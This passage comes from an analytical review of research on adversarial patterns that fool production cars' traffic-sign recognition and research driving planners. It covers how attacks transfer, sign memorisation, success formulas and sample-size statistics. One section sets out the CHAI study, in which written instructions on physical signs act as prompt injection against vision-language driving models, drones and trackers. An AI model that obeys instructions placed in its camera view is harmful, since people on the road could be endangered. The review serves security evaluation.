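They also suggest that the attacks fooled C2 on STOP signs but not on speed limits because the maker tuned the accuracy for each type of sign separately, according to what customers or road conditions required. That may be true, but the attacks differed as well. The surrogates for STOP signs were trained on a general collection of everyday photographs, and those for speed limits on a set of American road signs, so the speed-limit patterns may have transferred less well. All 18 attacks on speed limits failed, across three cars, which fits that explanation at least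 as well as a peculiarity of C2.

### What the manufacturers learned, and what the public did not

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results, and told C2's maker about the two successful attacks. Under their agreement with the companies, they did not say which car was which. The paper lists five candidate vehicles, each from a different brand, but the researchers tested only four of them. They explain in their conference slides that the anonymity protects the affected manufacturer.

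Security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before naming the product, but neither the paper nor the slides mention a fix, and the anonymity has no end date. Owners of the listed cars can't find out whether theirs is the vulnerable one. McAfee named both the car and the camera supplier in 2020, and both companies responded publicly, so readers could weigh their objections. C2's maker could not respond publicly without identifying itself.

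The anonymity also makes the result hard to check. Another group would have to test several of the listed cars to find C2, and might not recognise it after a software update. If none of the cars failed, the group could not tell whether the maker had fixed the flaw, the new patterns were weaker, or C2 was not in the sample.

Readers also can't tell whether any of the four cars share a supplier. Wang and colleagues say their sample represents at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they base that figure on the sales of the five candidate brands, not on information about what is inside their cars.

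### A later test with two cars

In November 2025, Ma and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the four-car study, reported their 97% success rate on two brands, using generated pictures to make false signs appear. Their method was stricter than the four-car study's in one respect, because they drove past each sign ten times instead of three. They placed the picture directly in front of the car or off to the side, on a sunny afternoon, while a person in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive they moved the car away and made sure the system had cleared its memory, so that one false detection could not count twice. If they tested both positions on both cars, they made 40 drives, and a 97% success rate means about one failed.

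The two studies tested different things, which may be why their results look like opposites. Wang and colleagues tried to make real signs disappear, while Ma and colleagues tried to make false ones appear, which is easier on a car that remembers whatever it has detected. Ma and colleagues also used a newer attack that had transferred much better between open detectors. Its average success rate across eight detectors, including the surrogate, was 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack under the same conditions.

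The 97% is also weaker evidence of transfer between cars than it seems. One of the two cars did not recognise STOP signs, so the researchers mainly used a false 5 km/h limit, and they tried a false "Children Crossing" sign on another car. If they tested only one kind of sign on each car, no single picture fooled both. The results would then show that the method works on more than one brand, but not that an attacker can expect a printed picture that fooled one car to fool the next.

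## Why can an attack fool a detector and still fail against the car?

The attacks that failed on C1, C3 and C4 did affect open detectors. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, six open detectors missed the altered STOP signs in 39.1% of frames on average, but only two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and car function kept a sign off a car's display. The cars may have had better detectors, but the researchers also found a cause in the software that processes the detector's output, which can turn a brief detection into a lasting one.

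### A sign that has gone

To test this, the researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds and then took it away. They waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 showed the spatial memorisation described earlier, responding as if the sign were still there, but C1 did not.

The long wait rules out ordinary object tracking as the explanation. Driving software commonly includes a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame and keeps the object through short gaps in detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by largely the same group, used tracker settings from two open driving systems and a research paper. With these settings, a tracker drops an object after 5, 6 or 40 consecutive frames without a detection. At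 20 frames a second, even 40 frames last only two seconds, so a tracker of this kind would have dropped the sign long before the car moved.

Carmakers have good reasons to build in such a memory. A lorry can block the camera's view of a sign, and a forward-facing camera loses sight of a roadside sign shortly before the car reaches it. A car that changes the displayed limit as it passes the sign therefore has to remember the sign for at least the last few metres.

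The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A pattern that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, because one sufficiently long detection puts the sign into memory, while a pattern that creates a false sign has to work only once. Wang and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with an approach divided into two stretches. The attack never works in one and always works in the other, so its average success rate over all frames is 50%. A hiding attack with these rates fails on every drive, and an appearing attack succeeds on every drive.

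### From frames to drives

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into formulas that estimate the success rate for a whole drive from frame-by-frame measurements. Suppose researchers divide an approach of d metres into n equal segments, and the attack works in a fraction f_i of the frames in segment i. The car drives at speed v and must see a sign for at least time t to memorise it.

During that time the car covers v × t metres, so the approach contains

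m = d / (v × t)

memorisation segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. The formulas treat f_i as the probability that the attack works during one such chance, and they assume that the chances are independent. A hiding attack has to work every time:

hiding success = f_1^(m/n) × f_2^(m/n) × … × f_n^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f_1)^(m/n) × (1 − f_2)^(m/n) × … × (1 − f_n)^(m/n)

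The exponent m/n is the length of a measured segment divided by v × t, the distance the car needs to memorise a sign. If the segments are 5 metres long and the car needs 5 metres, the exponent is 1 and each segment counts as one chance. If the car needs 15 metres, the exponent is 1/3 and each segment counts as a third of a chance.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to RP2. They used measurements of stickers on a STOP sign, which were tuned and tested on the same open detector, YOLO v2. The 2023 study also includes these measurements, along with results for an ordinary sign.

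| Distance | RP2 sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |

If v × t is 5 metres, as for a car that needs one second at about 11 mph, the approach gives the car six chances. The hiding rate is the product of the six RP2 figures:

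0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1 ≈ 0.0065

An average success rate of 56.8% per frame becomes about 0.65% per drive. If v × t is 15 metres, the distance covered in one second at about 34 mph, there are only two chances, and the success rate per drive is the cube root of the same product, or about 19%.

Averaged over a range of speeds and memorisation times, the published rate is 6.6%, while the formula alone gives about 4.9%. The published figure is higher because Wang and colleagues take an ordinary average of the measured rates when one memorisation segment spans several measured segments. For example, when v × t is 15 metres, the three nearest segments average 25.2% and the three farthest 88.4%, and multiplying these gives 22% instead of 19%. Either way, the estimate is far below 56.8%.

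Frame averages also include views in which the detector misses even the ordinary sign, as the column for that sign shows. By the same calculation, YOLO v2 missed the ordinary sign in 49.6% of frames, mostly because it could not detect any STOP sign beyond 20 metres, so the stickers added only about seven percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The screening score that Morgulis and colleagues used avoids this problem by leaving out views in which the detector misses the ordinary sign.

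The hiding formula works better than the frame average when a detector can recognise signs only at short range. It gives the unaltered sign a hiding rate of 0%, because the detector never misses that sign within 10 metres, whereas the frame average makes the same sign look like a fairly successful attack.

The choice of measure can also change which attacks seem worth developing. According to the slides, some refinements to hiding attacks raise the frame-level rate by more than 20% but the estimated system-level rate by only about 1%. A refinement that hides the sign at distances where the attack already works well adds little to the system-level rate if the car can still read the sign at another distance.

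### Why a false sign is at least as easy

Hiding attacks can succeed far less often than appearing attacks. If each works in half the frames at every distance and the car gets five chances to memorise the sign, a hiding attack succeeds on about 3% of drives and an appearing attack on about 97%.

For the same set of frame-level rates, the formulas never make appearing harder than hiding, provided that m is at least 1. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which says that the geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers is never greater than their ordinary average. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.)

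Let G be the geometric mean of the rates f_i, and H the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f_i. The hiding rate is then G^m and the appearing rate is 1 − H^m. If the ordinary average of the f_i is a, the average of the failure rates is 1 − a. The inequality gives G ≤ a and H ≤ 1 − a, so

G + H ≤ 1.

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and raising such a number to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it. Therefore

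G^m + H^m ≤ G + H ≤ 1,

and rearranging gives G^m ≤ 1 − H^m, so the hiding rate is at most the appearing rate. The two are equal when m is 1 and the attack works equally well at every distance, or when it works always or never.

The formulas don't apply when m is below 1, because the car then passes the sign before it has had time to memorise anything. If the attack works in half the frames and m is 0.5, for example, they give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing, which reverses the order.

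The proof in the four-car paper expands the products in a way that is exact only when the exponent m/n is 1, but the result holds for other exponents by the argument above. It doesn't require independence either, at least when each measured segment counts as one chance, because the probability that an attack works in every segment can't exceed its lowest rate in any segment, and the probability that it works at least once can't be less than its highest rate.

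Real hiding and appearing attacks rarely have the same frame-level rates, so the theorem doesn't rank any two particular patterns. The slides compare a hiding attack and an appearing attack proposed in the same earlier study. The appearing attack looked harder by frame counts, but the hiding attack was much harder by system-level estimates.

Ma and colleagues relied on memorisation to interpret their own appearing attack. In night tests on open detectors, their false STOP sign succeeded in 47.8% of frames, and they argued that the success rate against a whole system with memory could still reach 100%. They inferred this from the per-frame results and did not test it in commercial cars at night, as they drove those cars past the signs only on a sunny afternoon.

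A false sign on the display also doesn't guarantee that a car will stop, because one brief detection may be enough to light the icon but come too late to make the car brake. Ma and colleagues tested four sets of false STOP signs in a driving simulator, ten times each. The simulated car stopped every time for their own signs and never for those made with earlier methods. They attribute the difference mainly to distance, because the detector recognised the older SIB poster only from about 15 metres, which left too little time to influence the car's decision.

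### Does memory explain the results on the cars?

Wang and colleagues also applied the formula to their transfer tests on open detectors. The average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to an estimated 12.6% of drives, much closer to the 6.67% they found on the cars. If each of the 30 combinations had an independent 12.6% chance of success, two or fewer would succeed about a quarter of the time. The car results are compatible with the estimate, but this is a weak test because many other explanations would also predict a low rate.

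The estimate of 0.65% is probably too low because it assumes that misses are independent. A detector that misses a sign at 20 metres because of the sign's pattern and the light is more likely to miss it at 15 metres as well. With the RP2 figures and six chances, the true hiding rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how strongly the misses are correlated. The upper limit is 10% because the attack works only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres.

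The formula also treats the share of frames missed as the probability that the car fails to memorise the sign, but that probability depends on how the car's software uses detections. Suppose a car films 20 frames a second and the detector misses half of them at random. Hiding the sign would be easy if the software needs an unbroken second of detections, since any given second has about a one-in-a-million chance of providing it, but nearly impossible if a single frame is enough. The memory test used exposures of one second or more, so it put an upper limit on the time some cars need but did not establish the minimum time or how many missed frames they tolerate.

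On the same STOP signs, the attacks worked on C2 but not on C1. This is harder to explain, because only C2 had memorisation, which should have made it harder to fool. Memorisation was therefore probably not the main difference between the two cars.

The scoring rule may partly explain the puzzle. An attack failed if the STOP sign appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it. A car without memory might show the icon briefly at 25 metres and then lose it, and the attack would still count as a failure. The rule therefore made hiding the sign almost as hard on C1 as on a car with memory. To measure what memory adds, a tester would have to record how long the icon stayed on and whether it was still visible when the car reached the sign.

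This could explain why C1 was not easier to fool, but not why C2 was. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, and C2 could memorise a sign in one second. Under the formula's assumptions, a pattern would have to work about 98% of the time to have an even chance of hiding the sign on all three drives. Two patterns hid it from C2 on all three. C2's detector, its confidence threshold or some other part of its software must have been so vulnerable to these patterns that it had almost no detections to store in memory.

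All of the attacks failed on the speed-limit functions of C2, C3 and C4, which are known to use memorisation. Memorisation is a plausible reason for some of these failures, but the attacks would also have failed if the cars' detectors had read the altered signs correctly in every frame. The dashboard would look the same either way, so the tests don't show how many attacks memorisation stopped.

### The effect of driving slowly

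The formulas imply that test speed matters. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the car has far fewer chances to memorise the sign at the higher speed. The table shows how this would affect a car that needs one second, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at every distance, and an appearing attack that works 10% of the time.

| | 5 mph | 30 mph |
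|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 50 m | 22 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Chances to memorise the sign | About 22 | About 4 |
| Success of the hiding attack | 9% | 68% |
| Success of the appearing attack | 91% | 32% |

The same hiding attack would usually fail in a parking-structure test and usually succeed on an ordinary road. The four-car study tested only hiding attacks, and at low speeds, so its results may understate how well they would work in traffic. A slow test of appearing attacks may instead overstate the danger.

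These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the memorisation time. A car that needs only a tenth of a second would still have about 37 chances at 30 mph, and the hiding attack would succeed 2% of the time. Faster driving could also blur the camera image, which might weaken a finely printed pattern but also make an ordinary sign harder to read. Repeating the drives at several speeds with ordinary and altered signs would separate these effects.

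The attack's failures on C1, C3 and C4 are therefore weaker evidence about road speeds than about 5 mph. C2's two detection failures are more likely to carry over to road speeds, because a pattern that stays hidden throughout a long, slow approach would need to stay hidden for much less time on a faster one.

### When detection errors don't reach the brakes

A car can withstand a hiding attack even without long-term memory. In a 2023 study, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks on STOP signs would make a complete automated driving system run the sign. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four open detectors missed them at each distance. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and randomly removed the sign from its detections at the measured rates.

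The simulated system included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open driving software Apollo, and controls for speed and steering. The researchers tested five attack-detector pairs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks made the detectors miss the STOP sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, about 45% on average. None made the car run the sign at any speed where it reliably stopped for an ordinary one.

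The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. One SIB attack hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but the detector still found it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker picked up the sign while the car could still stop in time. Missing the sign much farther away didn't matter, because the car didn't need to brake yet.

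To test this explanation, the researchers redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for stopping. The table compares three attacks before and after the redesign. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign.

| Attack and detector | Version | Frames missed | STOP signs run, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 0% | – | – |
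| RP2, YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 10%* | 80% | 100% |

\* With a further change to the attack, which had no effect at this speed without it.

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 62.3% of frames and made the car run it on every drive at 35 mph. The original RP2 attack hid the sign in more frames, 71.2%, but never made the car run it at 25 mph. A detector's average miss rate is a poor predictor of what the car will do because it weights all frames equally, including those that don't affect braking.

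The redesigned attacks also did better at higher speeds, which fits the concern about slow tests, though the reason is partly different. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and the attacks work better.

The original attacks' lack of effect depended on the simulated car's settings. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the sign in 18% of runs on average. The rate reached 50% with gentle braking and tracker settings from another open driving system, Autoware. Attacks on other objects also had larger effects. A printed T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, even without the redesign.

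The simulator removed detections at random, which may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is. A tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row, and random removal produces fewer long runs of misses than a real pattern would if it kept the sign undetected for seconds at a time. The independence assumption in the memorisation formula has the same weakness.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to test attacks on running hardware. Its own tests used small research robots and assumed an attacker already inside the vehicle's software, so they don't show how a production car would respond to a printed sign. The four-car study used production cars but recorded only what they displayed. Its results for C2 show that the car can miss an altered STOP sign, but not whether it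 would have braked for an ordinary one.

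## Do attacks transfer between driving models that go from images to driving decisions?

Traffic sign recognition only identifies what a sign shows, and other software decides how to drive. Researchers also build end-to-end planners, single trained systems that turn camera images, often along with the car's speed and route, into a planned path or a steering command. Vision-language driving models use words for part of the process of getting from image to action. DriveLM, for example, answers questions such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead before it produces a driving command. An attack on either kind of model has to change the driving decision, so it may fail to transfer even if two models make the same mistake about an object.

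### Why agreement on objects is not enough

Two sign detectors should give the same answer to the same STOP sign, but two planners can register the same stopped lorry and still plan different paths. One may wait behind it while the other passes it, and both paths may be safe. A pattern that hid the lorry from both planners could change one path a lot and the other hardly at all.

Many planners choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. The network scores every candidate, and the planner returns the one with the highest score. Suppose, for illustration, that planner A gives waiting a score of 0.62 and passing 0.60, while planner B gives them 0.70 and 0.40. A pattern that lowers the score for waiting by 0.05 and raises the score for passing by 0.05 makes planner A pass the lorry, but planner B still waits. (A model that outputs a steering angle directly has no such tipping point. Its angle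 shifts by a larger or smaller amount, and the tester has to decide how many degrees count as a success.)

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, provide some evidence that disturbing a planner's view of the road doesn't necessarily change its decision. They attacked four research planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates planned paths in recorded traffic scenes. Each path scores up to 1, or zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. One of their comparison attacks alters the image to change the network's internal description of it as much as possible. This cut GTRS-DP's average score from 0.78 to 0.62 but had no real effect on DiffusionDrive, which scored 0.91 before and 0.92 after. The researchers' own attack, DERAIL, targets the planned path instead. With the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, it cut DiffusionDrive's score to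 0.37.

They also measured how closely gradients agreed, using the cosine introduced earlier. In two recorded drives, DERAIL's gradient had an average cosine of 0.35 and 0.50 with the gradient of a separate collision measure. For an attack that tries to raise the planner's training loss, the figures were −0.02 and −0.07. Even an attacker with full access can therefore push in a direction almost unrelated to crashing. An attacker using a surrogate has a further problem, because the target may rank its candidate paths differently from the surrogate.

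### Twelve pairs of planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested transfer in June 2026 with universal perturbations, each a single alteration added to every frame from a camera. They tuned one on each of four planners and tried it unchanged on the other three, which gives 12 source-target pairs. Three of the planners (GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense) belong to one family, and the fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a different architecture.

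The paper reports near-zero transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners but gives no figures for those six pairs. Some of the effect carried over from one GTRS planner to another. The table shows the results for perturbations tuned on GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense.

| Surrogate | Target | Score before | Score after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 | 0.78 | 6.3% | 10.1% |
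| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87 | 0.81 | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.80 | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 | 0.81 | 11.4% | 15.2% |

Perturbations tuned on the target model itself did far more damage, bringing GTRS-DP down to 0.09, GTRS-Aug to 0.49 and GTRS-Dense to 0.57. The perturbation tuned on GTRS-DP had about 30% as much effect on GTRS-Dense as the one tuned on GTRS-Dense itself. In the other direction, the figure was about 9%.

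Every collision percentage is a multiple of 1/79, so the test probably covered 79 scenes. That would mean each pair had only three to five extra collisions, too few to show which pairs transfer best. For instance, GTRS-DP's perturbation lowered GTRS-Dense's score more than GTRS-Dense's perturbation lowered GTRS-DP's, but GTRS-Dense's perturbation caused more extra collisions.

The study also lists a 100% attack success rate for all four pairs in the table, but this doesn't show complete transfer, because the researchers counted any drop in score as a success, however small. The size of the drop is a better figure to compare. In a separate test, a patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug on one drive, even though the planner's collision rate stayed the same.

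### Shared early stages

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to the parts the GTRS planners share. All three use the same backbone, prepare the camera images the same way, and convert them into a map of the surroundings with the same module. They differ mainly in how they plan a path from that map. A perturbation that corrupts the shared early stages can therefore keep some of its effect on another planner.

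DiffusionDrive has a different backbone and works on images with a quarter as many pixels. Shrinking an image can erase a fine pattern. For example, if neighbouring pixels alternate between slightly too bright and slightly too dark, averaging them into one pixel cancels the change. The researchers also point to differences in the later stages, where DiffusionDrive refines its candidate paths in two steps before choosing one.

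This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show which difference matters most, because DiffusionDrive is the only planner outside the family and it differs in backbone, image size and path selection at once. The results within the family suggest that the early stages are important, since attacks still transferred to some extent between planners whose later stages differ.

The researchers' explanation of why GTRS-DP was the better surrogate is weaker. They credit its 100 refinement steps, which they say lead to broader corruption of the internal map. But according to their implementation notes, they cut the steps to five to save memory while tuning attacks on this planner.

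### A patch that steered a related planner

*Beyond Crash* (February 2026) tested a much more successful attack. The attacker's car drives in front of the victim's and shows patterns on a rear screen, each tuned to make the victim's planner steer in a certain direction. The aim is to lead the victim along a route the attacker chooses, without a crash.

For the transfer test, the researchers tuned the patterns on one version of a planner called TCP and tested them in a simulator on two variants of another version. Both versions use a ResNet-34 backbone, but they differ in the size of a later component and in the parts that produce the driving commands. One variant had also received extra training on another set of driving data. The researchers ran each variant on four routes.

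The first variant followed the attacker's route to the end all four times. The second did so twice, and covered 89% and 79% of the other two routes. The paper's text gives a figure of 100% without mentioning these two shortfalls, which appear in its table.

Individual patterns worked less reliably than one would guess from the route figures. After the attacker switched patterns, the first variant's steering moved in the intended direction in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the route, and the second variant's in 71% to 76%. Chance might give about half. The car could still complete the route because the attacker watched it through a rear camera and corrected its course by switching patterns, which a plain transfer attack doesn't allow. The transfer test also had no runs behind a car with a blank screen, so part of the effect may come from the planner's tendency to follow the vehicle ahead.

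The paper's introduction claims broader transfer, based on tests with TCP and SimLingo, a vision-language driving model. The attack led each model to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. However, the researchers seem to have tuned the patterns for each model using its weights. If so, the result shows that the method works on two kinds of model, but not that a pattern tuned on one would steer the other.

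### Does closeness explain the difference?

The two studies' results are consistent if transfer depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. The TCP versions use the same type of backbone and share most of their design, and the patterns carried over well. The GTRS planners share their early stages but not their later ones, and a small part of the effect carried over. DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners have much less in common, and almost none of the effect carried over.

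But the studies also differ in other ways that favour the TCP attack. DERAIL's perturbations could change each pixel only slightly, while the patterns on the screen could take any colour. Looser limits had also raised transfer rates between image classifiers. A large, bold pattern is more likely to survive a change in image size than a faint one. The attacker in the TCP test could also correct mistakes along the way. Isolating the effect of similarity would require testing the same patterns on both related and unrelated planners.

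Attacks don't always transfer between similar models either. In *UniAda* (2026; journal version 2024), Zhang, Keung and colleagues tuned perturbations on the driving model CILRS and tested them on a close relative, CILR. Both models have the same type of backbone and were trained on the same simulated driving data. The main difference is that CILRS has an added component that predicts the car's speed. With full access to each model, the attack shifted the steering by an average of 29.2° on CILRS and 25.6° on CILR, so both were easy to mislead. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer from CILRS to CILR as weak, both for their own attack and for two earlier ones.

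The researchers attribute the failure to transfer to the attack's dependence on the surrogate's internal structure. Their set-up may have made the problem worse, because they limited the change to 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the limit in the DERAIL tests, and tuned each perturbation on a single video of 18 to 66 images. A faint pattern fitted to so few images can contain few features that another model would share. Attacks on near-identical speech recognisers had also failed to transfer.

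Among production cars, attacks are therefore most likely to transfer between two software versions from the same maker, particularly if the maker developed the newer network from the older one. Planners from different makers may differ as much as DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP do, in which case success against one is little evidence that the attack will work on the other. An outsider usually can't tell how similar two production planners are.

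### Signs that give instructions

Vision-language models are open to a different kind of attack because they can read text in images. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written instructions in the camera's view. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it encounters as a command from its user. The signs misdirected DriveLM in up to 81.8% of cases, a simulated drone choosing a place to land in up to 72.8%, and a system that tracks objects from the air in up to 95.5%. In tests with a real robotic vehicle, the success rate exceeded 87%.

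These figures are not rates of pure transfer, because the attacker in this study is allowed to query the target model and use its answers to improve the sign, and also knows the model's standing instructions. Burbano and colleagues also report average transferability above 70%, but one of their aims was a sign that keeps working in images they had not used for tuning, and a sign can do that without affecting a different model.

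Text may transfer between models differently from a pixel pattern, because it relies on an ability that developers build in on purpose, while a pixel pattern exploits sensitivities that no developer intended. Two vision-language models with unrelated architectures may both read "Proceed" correctly, even if their gradients are very different. The same sign would have no effect on a planner that can't read, even if that planner shared a backbone with one of the models. Similarity of architecture may therefore be a poor guide to which models a written sign affects.

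But a model that reads the sign may not act on it. In one example, DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Go Onward". It also stopped when the sign read "Proceed", but drove on when the researchers kept that word and changed the colours. If success depends on such details, a sign adjusted to one model could fail on another that reads it equally well. A clean test would show several models the same finished sign, along with a control sign of the same size and colours that carries an irrelevant message.

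A written sign is also not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because people can read it too. Drivers would probably notice a sign telling them to proceed towards pedestrians, but they would not obey it.

### Research models and small robots

None of these four studies tested a production car. Bouzidi and colleagues say that commercial-grade systems, including examples from Waymo and Nvidia, already use planners of the kind they attacked, but their own four targets were research models. They added the perturbations to recorded images digitally, as an attacker with access to the camera feed could. Zhang and colleagues also used recorded video, so a wrong steering angle in one frame did not change what the camera showed in the next.

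*Beyond Crash* also includes a physical test with a small remote-controlled car driving indoors and a phone as the screen. Without a pattern, the car steered almost straight, at 1.4° on average in one of the two rooms. Patterns for left and right changed this to 20.5° to the left and 13.1° to the right. This shows that the patterns can work through a real camera, but the experiment did not test transfer between planners.

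A production car may also have safeguards that the research planners lack. The planners in the DERAIL study output the highest-scoring path without any further safety check. In a car with separate emergency braking, an attack could change the planned path and still not cause a collision. A tester would need to record the steering and braking to detect this, because a dashboard icon doesn't show which path the planner chose.

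## How many car models must be tested before a result is general?

One car model is enough to show that a printed sign can fool a production car. To show that fewer than 10% of car models are vulnerable, a tester would need to try the attack on at least 29 independently chosen models and have it fail on all of them. Wang and colleagues ran the largest of the car tests described above, which covered four models.

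### What each kind of repetition measures

A tester can repeat a car test in several ways, and each way answers a different question.

| What the tester adds | What it helps to measure | Number in the four-car study |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | How reliably one pattern works on one car | 3 per pattern |
| Patterns | How many patterns of this kind work on that car | 6 per sign type |
| Sign types | Whether the weakness extends to other signs | 2, though only one car read both |
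| Cars of the same model | Whether the tested car is typical of its model | No second car reported |
| Car models | How common the weakness is across the market | 4 |

More drives can't make up for too few car models. Suppose a tester drives past a sign m times in each of k car models and averages the success rates. Let B be the variance between models (how much their true rates differ) and W the variance between drives in the same car. If the models and drives are independent, the variance of the average is

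B/k + W/(k × m).

Extra drives reduce only the W term, the variance between drives of the same model. W was probably already small in the four-car study, because every pattern worked on all three drives or none. If a quarter of all car models always fail and the rest never do, W is zero and B, the variance between models, is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The average failure rate over four models then has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, whether the tester makes three drives per car or 3,000. With 40 models, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

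The number of patterns matters when comparing two cars. Two of the six STOP-sign patterns worked on C2 and none worked on C1, so the cars clearly reacted differently to those two patterns. It's much less clear that C2 is easier to fool in general, because a different six patterns might have favoured C1. If two successes fell at random among the 12 combinations of pattern and car, both would land on the same car 45% of the time.

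### Confidence limits for small samples

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact binomial method excludes a rate as too low if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and as too high if a result at least as low would be equally rare.

For three successes in three drives, the lower limit L solves

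L³ = 0.025,

which gives 29%. The upper limit is 100%, because a pattern that always works would produce exactly this result. For one vulnerable car model among four, the lower limit is the share at which a sample of four would contain at least one vulnerable model 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − L)⁴ = 0.025.

The lower limit is 0.6%. The upper limit is 81%, because if 81% of models were vulnerable, a sample of four would contain no more than one vulnerable model 2.5% of the time.

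| Result | Rate being estimated | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 drives | Success of one pattern on one car | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 drives | Success of one pattern on one car | 0% to 71% |
| 2 of 6 patterns | Share of similar patterns that hide a STOP sign from C2 | 4% to 78% |
| 1 of 4 car models | Share of car models with a vulnerable function | 0.6% to 81% |
| 1 of 2 car models | Share vulnerable among models that read STOP signs | 1% to 99% |
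| 1 of 1 car model | Share of car models that are vulnerable | 2.5% to 100% |

The limits for drives assume that each drive is independent and has the same chance of success. Wang and colleagues kept the light within a narrow range, which helps keep that chance constant. It also limits their result to those conditions, so tests on a cloudy morning would estimate a different success rate.

The limits for patterns assume that the six patterns are a random sample of a larger set, but they came from three attacks the researchers chose as the most promising.

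The limits for car models assume that the tester drew the models at random from the market and that the models' results are independent. The researchers used cars they could borrow or rent, all from popular brands and recent model years. Nobody knows whether that makes the sample more or less vulnerable than average. The limits account only for chance in a random draw, so the real uncertainty is greater.

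"Vulnerable" also has a narrow meaning here. It means that at least one of the patterns tried hid a sign on every drive.

### Three identical results still carry information

Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for any single combination. The three drives for each combination either all succeeded or all failed, so the variance is zero, and many tests divide by the standard deviation. They add that such data match the hypothesis perfectly and so confirm it without further testing.

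This is true of a t-test or a z-test that uses the sample's own standard deviation, but not of exact binomial methods. The researchers used a binomial test for the overall rate, and it would have worked equally well on a single combination.

As an example, take their remark that C2's failures were more frequent than the published transfer rates had suggested. If RP2's true success rate were the published 18.9%, three successes in a row would happen 0.7% of the time. For SIB, with a published rate of 46.1%, they would happen about 10% of the time. The comparison with RP2 is therefore fairly strong and the one with SIB is weak. (Both are generous to the claim, because each attack had ten chances across the cars and sign types, and the published rates count video frames, not drives.)

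C2 missed the STOP sign on six of the 18 drives past altered signs, and those six were all the drives past two of the patterns. If the pattern made no difference and the six misses fell at random, they would fill exactly two patterns in only 15 of 18,564 possible arrangements, or less than 0.1%, so luck on individual drives is a very poor explanation. The researchers kept the light within limits, but a change in it could still have affected all three drives past a pattern if they made those drives in succession.

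Identical results don't confirm the hypothesis, because they can occur by chance. A fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers point out that the car has several opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, so each drive contains more than one test. That makes a chance result less likely, but the tests within a drive share the same light, pattern and car, and the driver sees only the final display.

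Wang and colleagues considered making 30 drives per sign but found this impractical. At their reported pace, 30 drives past each of 14 signs would take more than 20 hours per car, and the light would change completely in that time. Testers can still calculate useful statistics from fewer drives. Ten successes in ten drives would raise the lower confidence limit on the success rate from 29% to 69%, and 30 in 30 would raise it to 88%. The extra drives would give a better estimate of reliability on one car, but no evidence about other car models.

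### When no car fails

It is hardest to decide how many models to test when the claim is negative, such as "this attack doesn't work on commercial cars". Testing only some of the models on the market can't prove that none are vulnerable, but it can put an upper limit on the share that are.
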